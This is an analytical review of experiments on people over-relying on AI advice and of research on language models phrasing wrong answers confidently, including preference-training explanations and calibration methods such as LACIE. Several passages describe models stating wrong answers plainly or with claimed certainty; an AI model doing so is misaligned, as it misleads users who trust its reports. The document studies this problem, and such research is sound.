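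Accepting the AI's answers to save effort becomes a problem when someone else pays for the errors. For example, an insurer might pay its staff 6 pence for each claim they assess correctly and lose £5 on each one they get wrong. Over 100 claims, suppose an employee who accepts every answer from the AI makes 10 more errors than one who does the work. The extra errors cost the insurer £50, while the employee saves effort worth £1. About £1 in bonuses would make the employee willing to do the work. Holstein and colleagues also accept that workers may reasonably prefer to save effort when little is at stake.

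Effort also makes it harder to show that a participant decided badly. Someone who would be right 70% of the time alone might accept an answer with a 40% chance of being right. With 6 pence at stake, working alone would earn them 1.8 pence more on average, so accepting the answer is still the better choice if avoiding the effort is worth more than that to them. In the experiment by Holstein and colleagues, participants earned an average of £1.81 for a median of 12 minutes, or about 2.5 pence every ten seconds, so valuing the effort at 1.8 pence isn't unreasonable. Researchers who want to call such choices mistakes need stakes that are large compared with the effort, or a measure of how much participants mind it.

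### A bonus for solving the problem yourself

Holstein and colleagues tested their bonus with 180 people recruited online. Each participant had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photos into 16 categories. For each photo, they saw the AI's label and its confidence on a four-level scale, then chose to accept the label or classify the photo themselves. If they chose to classify it, they saw a grid of the 16 categories without the AI's label.

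The researchers picked photos so that people and the AI would each get about half of them right alone. Ten were about equally hard for both, ten were easier for the AI and ten were easier for people. They assigned 60 participants at random to each of three pay schemes:

| | Standard pay | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a right answer | 6 pence | 3 pence | 3 pence |
| Extra if the participant chose to solve it | None | 3 pence | 6 pence if the AI's confidence was below 50%, otherwise none |
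| Accepted the AI's label | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's label | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Final answers right | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photos completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

All three schemes paid for right answers, and none deducted money for wrong ones. The experiment therefore tests the effect of paying extra for independent work. It does not compare paying for accuracy with paying a flat fee.

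Both bonuses made people accept far fewer labels, but many participants chose to solve the photo and then entered the AI's label. They could earn the bonus even when their label matched the AI's. With the fixed bonus, a participant who was sure the AI was right could earn 3 pence by accepting its label or 6 pence by choosing "solve" and entering the same one. Some participants said they did this for the money.

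The researchers tried to set the fixed bonus so that solving every photo would earn as much as accepting every label. They assumed that someone solving would have time for 15 photos and get half right, which earns 45 pence. Accepting 30 labels, half of them right, also earns 45 pence. But someone who copied all 30 labels through the "solve" option would earn 90 pence.

Not every matching answer was copied, since people who do their own work sometimes agree with the AI. But the number of photos completed also suggests that many people in the fixed-bonus group were copying. They chose to solve far more often than the standard group, yet completed at least as many photos in the same five minutes.

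Paying the bonus only for correct answers that differ from the AI's would stop people from copying the AI. It would also reward them for disagreeing whenever they were in doubt, so it could lead them to reject too many of the AI's correct answers.

### How strong the evidence for the bonus is

The reported statistics make the changes in accuracy look much more certain than they are. The targeted-bonus group was 1 percentage point more accurate than the standard group, a difference of about 0.09 standard deviations. The paper reports a t statistic of 5.04 for this difference, but with 60 people in each group it should be about 0.5 (0.09 × √30), below the value of about 2 needed for significance.

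The likely cause is how the researchers weighted the participants. They gave each person a weight of n ÷ (q × (1 − q)), where n is the number of photos completed and, for accuracy, q is the share answered correctly. Someone who got 64% of 25 photos right would have a weight of about 109. If the test treated these weights as numbers of people, 60 participants would count as about 6,500, and t would be about 5.0, almost exactly the value the paper reports.

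Given the number of participants, the targeted bonus could plausibly have changed accuracy by anything from a 3-point fall to a 5-point rise. Its largest apparent benefit was on photos that were easier for people, where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%, but that difference has a t statistic of only about 1.4. The overall falls in acceptance are much better supported, with t statistics of about 8.7 for the fixed bonus and 7.3 for the targeted one.

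The weighting also lowered the averages for the bonus groups, because people who accepted almost nothing got especially large weights. Averaging the results for the three types of photo instead gives acceptance rates of about 48% with standard pay, 21% with the fixed bonus and 33% with the targeted bonus. If the figures for solving and then giving the AI's label are shares of all photos, adding them to these rates gives about 65%, 66% and 64%. By this rough estimate, people in all three groups ended up with the AI's answer about equally often.

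The falls in acceptance were also largest where accepting was the better choice:

| Photos | Standard pay | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier for the AI | 73.4% accepted | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Equally hard | 48.5% accepted | 17.7% | 32.4% |
| Easier for people | 22.1% accepted | 15.4% | 13.1% |

Even on standard pay, people could tell fairly well which photos the AI was likely to help with, probably because they could see its confidence as well as the photo. The last row is the closest measure of over-reliance. It fell modestly, with a t of about 2.4 for the targeted bonus and 1.5 for the fixed one. On photos that were easier for the AI, the targeted-bonus group accepted fewer labels than the standard group but was more accurate (87.1% compared with 81.4%), perhaps because they still used the AI's label after choosing to solve.

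People with the targeted bonus also reported more mental effort and worked more slowly. Multiplying the average number of photos completed by the average accuracy gives about 15.4 right answers per person in five minutes, compared with 16.3 for standard pay and 17.0 for the fixed bonus. An employer who wanted the most right answers in that time would have done better with either of the other two schemes.

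### Penalties and saying "I don't know"

A penalty for wrong answers gives people a reason to suspend judgment, which the photo task didn't allow. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers counted blank answers, random typing and statements such as "I don't know" as suspending judgment, but not tentative guesses.

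Some participants could get advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got nearly all of these questions wrong. In one experiment, the model answered live. In the others, participants saw one of three answers that the researchers had recorded for each question.

Two of the experiments involved no money for accuracy. Access to the AI reduced the share of questions on which people suspended judgment from 36% to 6% in one and from 44% to 3% in the other. The remaining three gave half of the participants stakes: $0.10 for a right answer, a loss of $0.10 for a wrong one and nothing for suspending judgment. The break-even probability was therefore 50%. These experiments differed in a few details:

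- **Rule stated once:** participants read the payment rule at the start and rated their confidence after each question.
- **Repeated reminders:** participants saw the payment rule with every question and didn't rate their confidence.
- **Automatic advice:** participants saw the same reminders, but the AI's answer appeared without their asking for it.

| Experiment and result | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
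|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule stated once: suspended judgment | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Rule stated once: answered correctly | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Repeated reminders: suspended judgment | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Repeated reminders: answered correctly | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Automatic advice: suspended judgment | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Automatic advice: answered correctly | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

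Among people with the AI, the penalty reduced the share of wrong answers from 89% to 81% when participants read the rule once, from 88% to 76% with reminders, and from 92% to 79% with automatic advice. These shares were still well above those of people who faced the penalty without the AI, who answered 32% to 46% of the questions wrongly.

At these rates, under the payment rule as stated, people with both stakes and the AI would lose an average of 36 to 39 cents over the six questions. Those with stakes but no AI would lose 3 to 7 cents, and someone who said "I don't know" every time would lose nothing. If participants assumed that the researchers would treat a negative total as zero, the penalty gave them less reason to be careful.

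Judged by outcome, people clearly over-relied on the AI when nothing was at stake. Only one of the AI's 18 recorded answers, a green turtle, clearly matched what the researchers accepted as correct, so someone who copied every answer would be right about 6% of the time. Without stakes, people with the AI were right 7% to 11% of the time, compared with 27% to 28% for people without it. Since the researchers assigned access at random, many people with the AI must have given a wrong answer to a question they would otherwise have got right.

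### How stakes improved the answers

People asked for less advice when they had money at stake. The average fell from 5.4 to 4.9 of the six questions when they had read the rule once, and from 5.3 to 4.5 with reminders. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that this may explain why participants' answers improved, but it can explain only part of the improvement. In the experiment that stated the rule once, participants would have gained about 0.14 right answers each if they had answered that extra half a question unaided, with a 33% chance of being right, instead of copying the AI. The actual gain was about 0.44.

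The experiment with automatic advice gives more direct evidence, because participants couldn't avoid seeing the AI's answer and stakes still doubled the share they got right, from 7% to 14%. They must have rejected more of the answers they saw. The researchers didn't record whether anyone looked things up elsewhere. But if the money had led many people to search the web, people without the AI should have improved too, and stakes made no difference to their correct answers in the two experiments with reminders.

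Access to the AI did not significantly weaken the effect of stakes on suspending judgment in any of the three experiments, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that it would. With reminders, stakes raised suspension by about 9 percentage points without the AI and 6 points with it. The odds of suspending judgment, which take account of the low starting rate, rose about 1.5-fold without the AI and nearly 5-fold with it. People with the AI responded to the penalty, but so few suspended judgment to begin with that even a large relative increase left most wrong answers in place.

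### Was it sensible to answer?

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in suspension can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the AI was almost always wrong. That holds if delegation is judged by its results, but participants didn't know how often the AI was wrong, so the argument doesn't show that they decided badly.

Participants could reasonably have expected much better advice. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right about the others. Participants never saw the name of the model they were using, and someone used to leading chatbots would have had little reason to expect this one to get nearly everything wrong.

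The confidence ratings support this reading. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 without stakes and from 38 to 74 with them. If a rating of 74 means a 74% chance of being right, answering would earn almost 5 cents on average, compared with nothing for suspending judgment, so people with the AI were mostly right to answer given what they believed.

People without the AI did worse by this standard. With stakes, their average confidence was 38, so answering a typical question would lose them about 2.5 cents, yet they answered 79% of the questions. Even if their confidence was zero every time they suspended judgment, it would have averaged only about 48 on the questions they answered, just below the break-even point.

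Rating confidence on a slider is different from betting on an answer, and people may rate an answer more highly once they have committed to it. With an average rating of 74, participants could also have been below 50 on some questions, which they should have declined. The ratings therefore can't prove that people with the AI decided well, but sensible delegation remains a possible explanation. To rule that out, the researchers would have had to tell participants how often the AI was right, or let them find out.

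When there were no stakes, participants lost no more by answering wrongly than by saying "I don't know", so copying the AI wasn't a poor decision, whatever they believed. The large effects in the unpaid experiments therefore show that access to an AI changes behaviour, but not that it makes people's judgment worse.

The ratings could also help explain why people stopped suspending judgment. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. But if the AI raises someone's confidence from 38 to 74, they will answer more often even if their threshold stays at 50. Comparing people who gave the same confidence rating with and without the AI would help separate these explanations. If those with the AI still answered more often, that would be evidence of a lower threshold. If they didn't, the problem would be misplaced confidence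 in the AI, and telling people how often it is right would be a more direct remedy than urging them to admit ignorance.

### "Cognitive surrender"

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

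Each participant answered seven puzzles, and some could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people, about two-thirds of whom had access to the chatbot. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

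The accuracy figures cover all participants. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with access got 71.0% right when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy, but by less than one would expect from the 79.8%. When the chatbot was wrong, participants consulted it and followed its answer on about 42% of puzzles, but their accuracy was only 14 points lower than without it. Roughly a third of the wrong answers they followed seem to have replaced a right one. In the other cases, people would probably have been wrong anyway, often by giving the same tempting answer.

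This is a problem for the way Shaw and Nave measure cognitive surrender. They define it as a lack of scrutiny, but count it whenever someone consults the chatbot and follows a wrong answer. A person who thinks hard, reaches the tempting wrong answer and sees the chatbot agree therefore also counts as having surrendered. When someone rejects the chatbot's wrong answer and solves the puzzle, Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive offloading", even though that person did the work themselves.

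Following the chatbot was also not obviously a bad policy. Across the two kinds of puzzle, people with access averaged about 51% right, compared with 46% for people without it, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time. Those with access would have done better still if they had distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Payment together with feedback

In another experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of their 450 participants $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and told them immediately whether each answer was right. The others got no bonuses or feedback. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so a guess was always worth making. Everyone also answered one puzzle without the chatbot, at a random point.

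| Result | No bonuses or feedback | Bonuses and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot's right answers, if consulted | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed the chatbot's wrong answers, if consulted | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy on the puzzle without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People who received bonuses and feedback rejected more wrong answers while following slightly more right ones. The gap between how often they followed right answers and how often they followed wrong ones grew from about 8 points to 35, so they weren't simply becoming more suspicious of the chatbot. This is better evidence of careful reliance than the photo experiment provides.

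The experiment can't show how much of this came from the money, because everyone who received bonuses also received feedback. Feedback could have had a large effect by itself. If the chatbot was equally likely to be right or wrong each time, someone who consulted it on three puzzles had a 7 in 8 chance of receiving at least one wrong answer. Feedback would reveal the error, which they might otherwise never notice. Two more groups, one with only bonuses and one with only feedback, would have separated the effects.

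Bonuses and feedback also made people much better at the puzzles themselves, with accuracy 22 points higher on the puzzle they did without the chatbot. Some of the extra rejections therefore probably came from people who had worked out the right answer and could see that the chatbot was wrong. People may not be able to work out the answer to a question like the capital of Vanuatu.

Accuracy with wrong advice was 12 points below this unaided accuracy among people who received neither bonuses nor feedback, and 19 points below it among those who received both. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, since each person answered only one puzzle unaided. But there is no sign that bonuses and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice, even though people followed less of it. Bonuses and feedback raised accuracy overall, and wrong advice then lowered it from a higher starting point.

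In the remaining experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some people 30 seconds per puzzle and others unlimited time. Participants consulted the chatbot on 50% of puzzles with the limit and 54% without it, and followed its wrong answers at similar rates (72% and 75%). If people follow an AI mainly to save effort, as the model by Holstein and colleagues assumes, a time limit might make them rely on it more. The results are only weak evidence against that assumption, because typing a question and reading the reply also take time.

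### Payment and confident phrasing

None of these experiments varied how sure the AI sounded. Holstein and colleagues showed a confidence level beside each label, but it was the same under every pay scheme. The recorded answers about films contained no expressions of doubt. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave its wrong answers confidently. The results therefore can't show whether paying for accuracy makes people less likely to believe a confident answer or more likely to notice a hedged one.

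The closest evidence comes from the weight-guessing experiments by Sah and colleagues, in which a confident tone still persuaded people who could win money for accuracy but received no feedback. Because everyone had the same incentive, the experiments don't show whether money weakens the effect.

A version of the capital-city game could test this by randomly assigning both the wording and the stakes, but it would need to change the stakes without changing the best policy. The payments in the film experiments changed both, because adding a penalty raised the break-even probability from 0 to 50%. A participant who began to suspend judgment might have been thinking more carefully or responding to the new rule. Multiplying every payoff by ten avoids this problem, because a game that pays $1 for a right answer and deducts $1 for a wrong one has the same break-even probability as one that uses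 10 cents. For players who care only about their average winnings, any change in behaviour would then come from taking more care.

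## How models phrase wrong answers, and attempts to retrain them

People usually accept a confident answer to a question they can't judge for themselves, so the harm depends on how often models sound sure when they are wrong. Researchers report this in two ways that are easy to confuse. The linguistic overconfidence rate is the share of a model's strongly worded answers that are wrong. Some studies instead give the share of wrong answers that are strongly worded. Suppose a model gets 100 answers wrong, starts one with "I'm certain" and the rest with "maybe", and never says "I'm certain" about a right answer. Its linguistic overconfidence rate is 100%, but only 1% of its wrong answers are strongly worded.

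### Models in 2026

Recent models rarely claim certainty when they are wrong, but they usually give no sign of doubt either. In May 2026, *Wrong with Confidence* tested five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 142 factual questions, without asking them to state their confidence. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers contained a word like "definitely", and 24.7% contained a hedge. The other 73.2% were plain statements or had a mild qualifier such as "likely". The models also hedged 11.1% of their right answers, so their wording was a poor guide to whether an answer was right (an AUC of 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing).

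Each question also had a version with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe was this chief?" left out Geronimo's name. The models asked for the missing detail, or declined to answer, about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and 52% of these answers were wrong, compared with 39% of answers to the full questions. They hedged 27% of their wrong answers to the incomplete questions and 22% of those to the full ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing detail or included the model's assumption.

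The researchers told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. They tested no proprietary models, but narrower tests that included them found similar problems. When four of Google's Gemini models misidentified sounds in *Can Foundation Models Hear What Made That Sound?* (2026), they used high-confidence language 92% to 100% of the time. In *MRI-Eval* (2026), hedging did not predict which of 5,460 free-text answers about MRI scanning were wrong.

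*Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) reports more favourable results. Across five models, 42% to 70% of wrong answers to unanswerable questions mentioned the underlying problem, and Claude had the highest rate. Counting any such mention is a broader measure than counting words like "maybe". The share of errors that carry a warning therefore depends heavily on the task and on what researchers count as a warning.

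Asking models to state their confidence as a number doesn't solve the problem. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six developers to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Of 167 wrong answers with a rating, 120 (72%) were rated 80 or above. In one part of the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated 123 answers at 90 or above. Those ratings averaged 98.5, but only 83% of the answers were right.

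Showing people a model's confidence can make them overconfident too. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) had people answer reasoning questions and estimate their chance of being right. At first, participants overestimated their accuracy by 4 percentage points. Seeing a model's answer made them more accurate, by roughly 6 or 7 points, but also increased their overestimate by 4.2 points. When they saw the model's confidence as well, the overestimate grew by 7.6 points, without a significant further gain in accuracy.

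### Whether a model's markers have a stable meaning

Even if a model uses "perhaps" differently from people, users could learn what it means if the model uses it consistently, just as players in the calibrated group learned to read Marvin's wording. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions.

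They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by having it answer the same question several more times and measuring what share of the new answers didn't contradict the sentence. The confidence the model attaches to a marker is the average over all sentences containing it. If "I think" appears in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its value is 0.8.

These values were fairly accurate for new questions from the same set, but less so for other sets. For GPT-5, the average error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A user who learns what "I think" means when GPT-5 answers history questions therefore can't assume it means the same in medicine. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks more stable, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12. But all its markers had similar values, so small errors were easy to achieve and users can learn little from the markers.

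Most models ranked their markers in a similar order from one set to the next, but much of this consistency came from plain statements, which Liu and Cohan had counted as a marker. When they left these out, the average rank correlation for one model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

This method measures whether a model's wording matches its confidence, not whether its answer is right. If a model wrongly gives Luganville as the capital of Vanuatu every time, it counts as fully confident. "I'm certain it's Luganville" would then report the model's confidence faithfully but still mislead the user.

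### Earlier audits

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues gave nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models 284 multiple-choice exam questions, each with 49 different prompts. With the ordinary prompt, only 5% of answers contained any epistemic marker (a phrase expressing certainty or doubt). Explicitly asking the models how certain they were raised this to about 65%, but six of the nine then used significantly more phrases expressing certainty than doubt.

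The models were wrong in 47% of strongly worded answers and 68% of hedged ones. Strengtheners appeared in 20% of all answers and 17% of wrong ones, which implies that the models were wrong about 55% of the time overall (0.20 × 0.47 ÷ 0.17). Strongly worded answers were therefore slightly more likely than average to be right, but they were wrong far too often to justify a phrase like "I'm certain".

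Rathi and colleagues found a lower linguistic overconfidence rate for GPT-4o, 15% across five languages, but 39% and 49% for two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. They also used exam questions, but gave each model ten example answers, half expressing certainty and half expressing doubt. Because the prompts, questions and definitions of strong wording differed, the drop from 47% to 15% doesn't measure progress over time.

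A model can also have a lower rate of strongly worded errors because it knows more, even if its phrasing is no better. Comparing each model's strongly worded errors with its overall errors helps separate the effect of knowledge from that of phrasing. The table uses Rathi and colleagues' English results and includes their estimate of the risk to users.

| Model | Wrong overall | Wrong when strongly worded | Overreliance risk |
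|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.0% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.3% | 35.6% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.6% | 38.0% | 25.2% |

GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong less often than its answers in general. For the two Llama models, strong wording had almost no relation to whether an answer was correct.

### Estimating how many errors people accept

The last column of the table multiplies two rates, as in the earlier comparison of English and Japanese:

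- overreliance risk = reliance on strengtheners × linguistic overconfidence rate

In English, people relied on 66.34% of openings with strengtheners, and 11.26% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong. The risk is therefore 0.6634 × 0.1126 = 7.47%, which means people would accept 7 or 8 wrong answers out of every 100 strongly worded ones.

The formula leaves out how often a model uses strengtheners. GPT-4o used them in about 42% of its English answers when Rathi and colleagues prompted it for markers, so the risk works out to about 3 accepted errors per 100 answers of any kind. A model that used strengtheners in 1% of answers could have the same 7.47% risk but cause far fewer of these errors.

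Wrong answers that are not strongly worded are a larger omission. Of 100 wrong answers with the mix of wording in *Wrong with Confidence*, about 2 would be strongly worded, 73 plain or mildly qualified, and 25 hedged. In the Marvin control setting, people relied on 89% of strongly worded answers (strengtheners), 86% of plain statements and about 10% of hedged answers (weakeners). At those rates, they would accept about 67 of the 100 wrong answers, only 2 of them strongly worded.

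This projection is rough, because people would probably treat "likely" with more caution than a plain statement, and hedges have much weaker effects when people can check the answer. But even if people accepted half of the hedged errors, about four in five accepted errors would come from the plain or mildly qualified group, so the formula would miss most of them.

A fuller estimate would cover every kind of wording:

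- accepted errors per answer = the sum, over each kind of wording, of (share of answers with that wording × share of those that are wrong × share of those errors that people accept)

Even this estimate treats all errors as equally serious. It should also weight each error by the harm it does, since accepting a wrong capital city is usually harmless, while accepting a wrong dose of medicine could be dangerous.

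### Why models avoid hedging

Zhou and colleagues trace the problem to preference training. A developer starts with a base model, which continues text, and trains it on examples of instructions and good replies. People then choose the reply they prefer from each of many pairs. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to reject replies that contain "I'm not sure", the language model learns to avoid the phrase.

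Evidence from language models and a reward model supports this explanation. Versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 without preference training used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the versions with it did the reverse. Zhou and colleagues also had a public reward model score replies to questions about capitals, with phrasings such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, replies with strengtheners 0.82 and replies with weakeners −1.86.

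Finally, they examined the human choices in the datasets used to train that reward model. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and strengtheners in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones. People were therefore biased against expressions of doubt, but they didn't favour explicit certainty. That fits the behaviour of recent models, which mostly give plain statements.

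The differences in the human choices are small, and they don't prove that people dislike hedges themselves. Hedged replies may also be more likely to be wrong or unhelpful, which would be a good reason to reject them. A cleaner test would ask people to choose between replies that differ only in the hedge. The reward-model scores come closer to this, but that reward model wasn't used to train GPT or LLaMA-2, so its scores show only what such training can reward.

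Later evidence is mixed. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) used a simulated listener, a language model that accepted or rejected answers based only on their phrasing. It accepted 40% of the right answers from the base version of Llama 3 8B and 98% of those from the chat version, which suggests that chat training made the model sound surer. With Mistral 7B, acceptance fell from 76% for the base version to 58% for the chat version. Developers train chat models in different ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training.

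*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work by Ulmer and colleagues in which models favoured decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. This finding fits the explanation but doesn't show the cause. Rathi and colleagues mention that overconfidence may also come from the online forum discussions in models' initial training text.

Another explanation, which *Wrong with Confidence* summarises from Kalai and colleagues, is that developers encourage guessing by scoring models on tests that count only right answers. In the terms of the incentivised games, these tests have a break-even probability of 0, because a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know". This can explain why a model answers when it should decline, but not why it leaves out the hedge, since "maybe it's Port Vila" and "it's Port Vila" would earn the same mark. Both explanations could therefore be right, with scoring encouraging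 the guess and preference training removing the hedge.

### Training against a listener

LACIE is a training method that rewards a model for how a listener responds to its phrasing as well as for being right. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained Mistral 7B as follows:

1. The model gives ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions, with some indication of how confident it is.
2. A program compares each answer with the correct one.
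3. A simulated listener reads each reply with the answer itself blanked out and estimates whether to accept it from the phrasing alone.
4. The researchers pair up replies to the same question and mark one of each pair as better.
5. They train the model to make the better replies more likely and the worse ones less likely, using a method called direct preference optimisation.

Right answers that the listener accepts and wrong answers that it rejects rank equal first, followed by right answers that it rejects and then wrong answers that it accepts. Hiding the answer matters because the listener otherwise tended to accept answers it would have given itself.

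Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then tested the method on people. Five crowdworkers judged the model's replies to 100 trivia questions, from before and after training. The researchers excluded replies to questions the crowdworkers already knew the answers to, leaving 79 from before training and 78 from after. Crowdworkers gained 1 point for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, lost 1 for accepting a wrong answer and lost 0.5 for rejecting a right one, but the points didn't affect their pay.

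| | Before LACIE | After LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 (84%) | 30 of 37 (81%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 (76%) | 17 of 41 (41%) |
| Total points | 6 | 33.5 |

The number of wrong answers that people accepted fell by 47%, while acceptance of right answers hardly changed. This is much better than a general fall in reliance, because people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. (The totals follow from the published counts and scoring.)

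Part of the improvement probably came from the model declining to answer, since people would reject "I don't know". In the automated test, LACIE raised the share of questions without an answer from 0.8% to 25.3%. The original model was right on about 33% of the questions that trained models later declined, compared with 62% of the others. With payoffs of +1/−1/0, declining those questions is a good policy on average, but users also lose some right answers. The model's overall accuracy fell from 55% to 45%, while its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at about 60%.

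Five crowdworkers are too few to show how people in general would respond, and the human test used a small base model, not a chatbot. The instructions also conflicted slightly with the scoring, because they told people to reject answers with less than a 50% chance of being right, but accepting earned more points on average only when that chance was above about 57%. If p is the chance that the answer is right, accepting earns an average of 2p − 1 points and rejecting earns 1 − 1.5p.

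The method can also make right answers sound more confident in undesirable ways. When asked when the Pearl Harbor attack happened, the trained model gave the correct month, claimed 100% confidence and added "Duh". Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that users may find this tone off-putting. The trained model also gave more details when it was right, but the training rewards whatever convinces the listener, so it doesn't ensure that those details are true.

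### Calibrating longer answers

A long answer can contain many claims, some much more certain than others, so accepting or rejecting the whole answer is too crude. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, call a model calibrated if people who read its text can make well-calibrated predictions about related questions. If a doctor reads a model's clinical note and gives several diagnoses a 60% chance each, about 60% of those diagnoses should be right.

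Researchers trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. In the first, the model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and another language model combined them into one paragraph that stated how certain each claim was. A claim that appeared in 90% of the paragraphs got much more confident wording than one that appeared in 5%. The researchers then trained the original model to write such summaries directly.

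In the second stage, the model writes a paragraph, and a reader assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer. This is a proper scoring rule, so on average the model does best when its text leads readers to the true probabilities. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the one that the model favours is right 60% of the time. If the text leads readers to give that answer a 60% chance, the average reward is −0.67, but it falls to −0.98 if the text makes them 90% sure.

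In tests with people and with simulated readers, the trained model was significantly better calibrated than models trained for factual accuracy alone, and about as accurate. The improvement extended to scientific questions and biographies, which were not part of the training. Calibration doesn't measure how many wrong answers people accept, so the results don't show whether this method would reduce over-reliance more than LACIE.

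The two methods also give readers different information. LACIE trains a model to get its answers accepted or rejected, using a fixed ranking of possible mistakes, while a stated probability lets readers apply their own break-even point. For example, "I'm about 70% sure" is good enough for choosing a film, but perhaps not a medicine.

A more recent method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning by Eikema and colleagues (2025), also trains models to hedge more appropriately. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, it improves the calibration of hedges. Only a test with readers can show whether this leads people to accept fewer wrong answers.

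### The cost of hedging more

A developer could reduce accepted errors without this training by making the model hedge everything, but people would then reject more right answers too. The LACIE test shows why both counts matter. If people had rejected all 79 of the original model's replies, they would have scored 23.5 points instead of 6, because the scoring penalises accepted errors more heavily than rejected right answers. After LACIE training, rejecting everything would have scored 22.5, but people scored 33.5, so the training was more useful than a blanket warning.

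Badly placed hedges would reduce this benefit, since people in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* also rejected many right answers that the system had hedged. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues note that treating a wrong answer accepted as worse than a right answer rejected, as they do, may not suit products where ease of use matters more than safety.

Companies may also have a commercial reason to avoid hedging, since participants in *REL-A.I.* were more willing to work again with the confident agent. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor who co-founded an AI company, argues that developers optimise for goals such as speed and user satisfaction, which are not the same as truth. If a company retrained a model to hedge and then kept training it on users' preferences, the hedges could disappear.

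Zhou and colleagues suggest training the people who compare replies to recognise their bias against doubt, and adding more examples of hedging to the data. They warn that swapping the labels on existing comparisons could introduce new biases. Telling people which replies are wrong before they choose might also help, because they may often not learn of the errors otherwise. Students in the courtroom experiments preferred the more confident witness only until they learned of an error.
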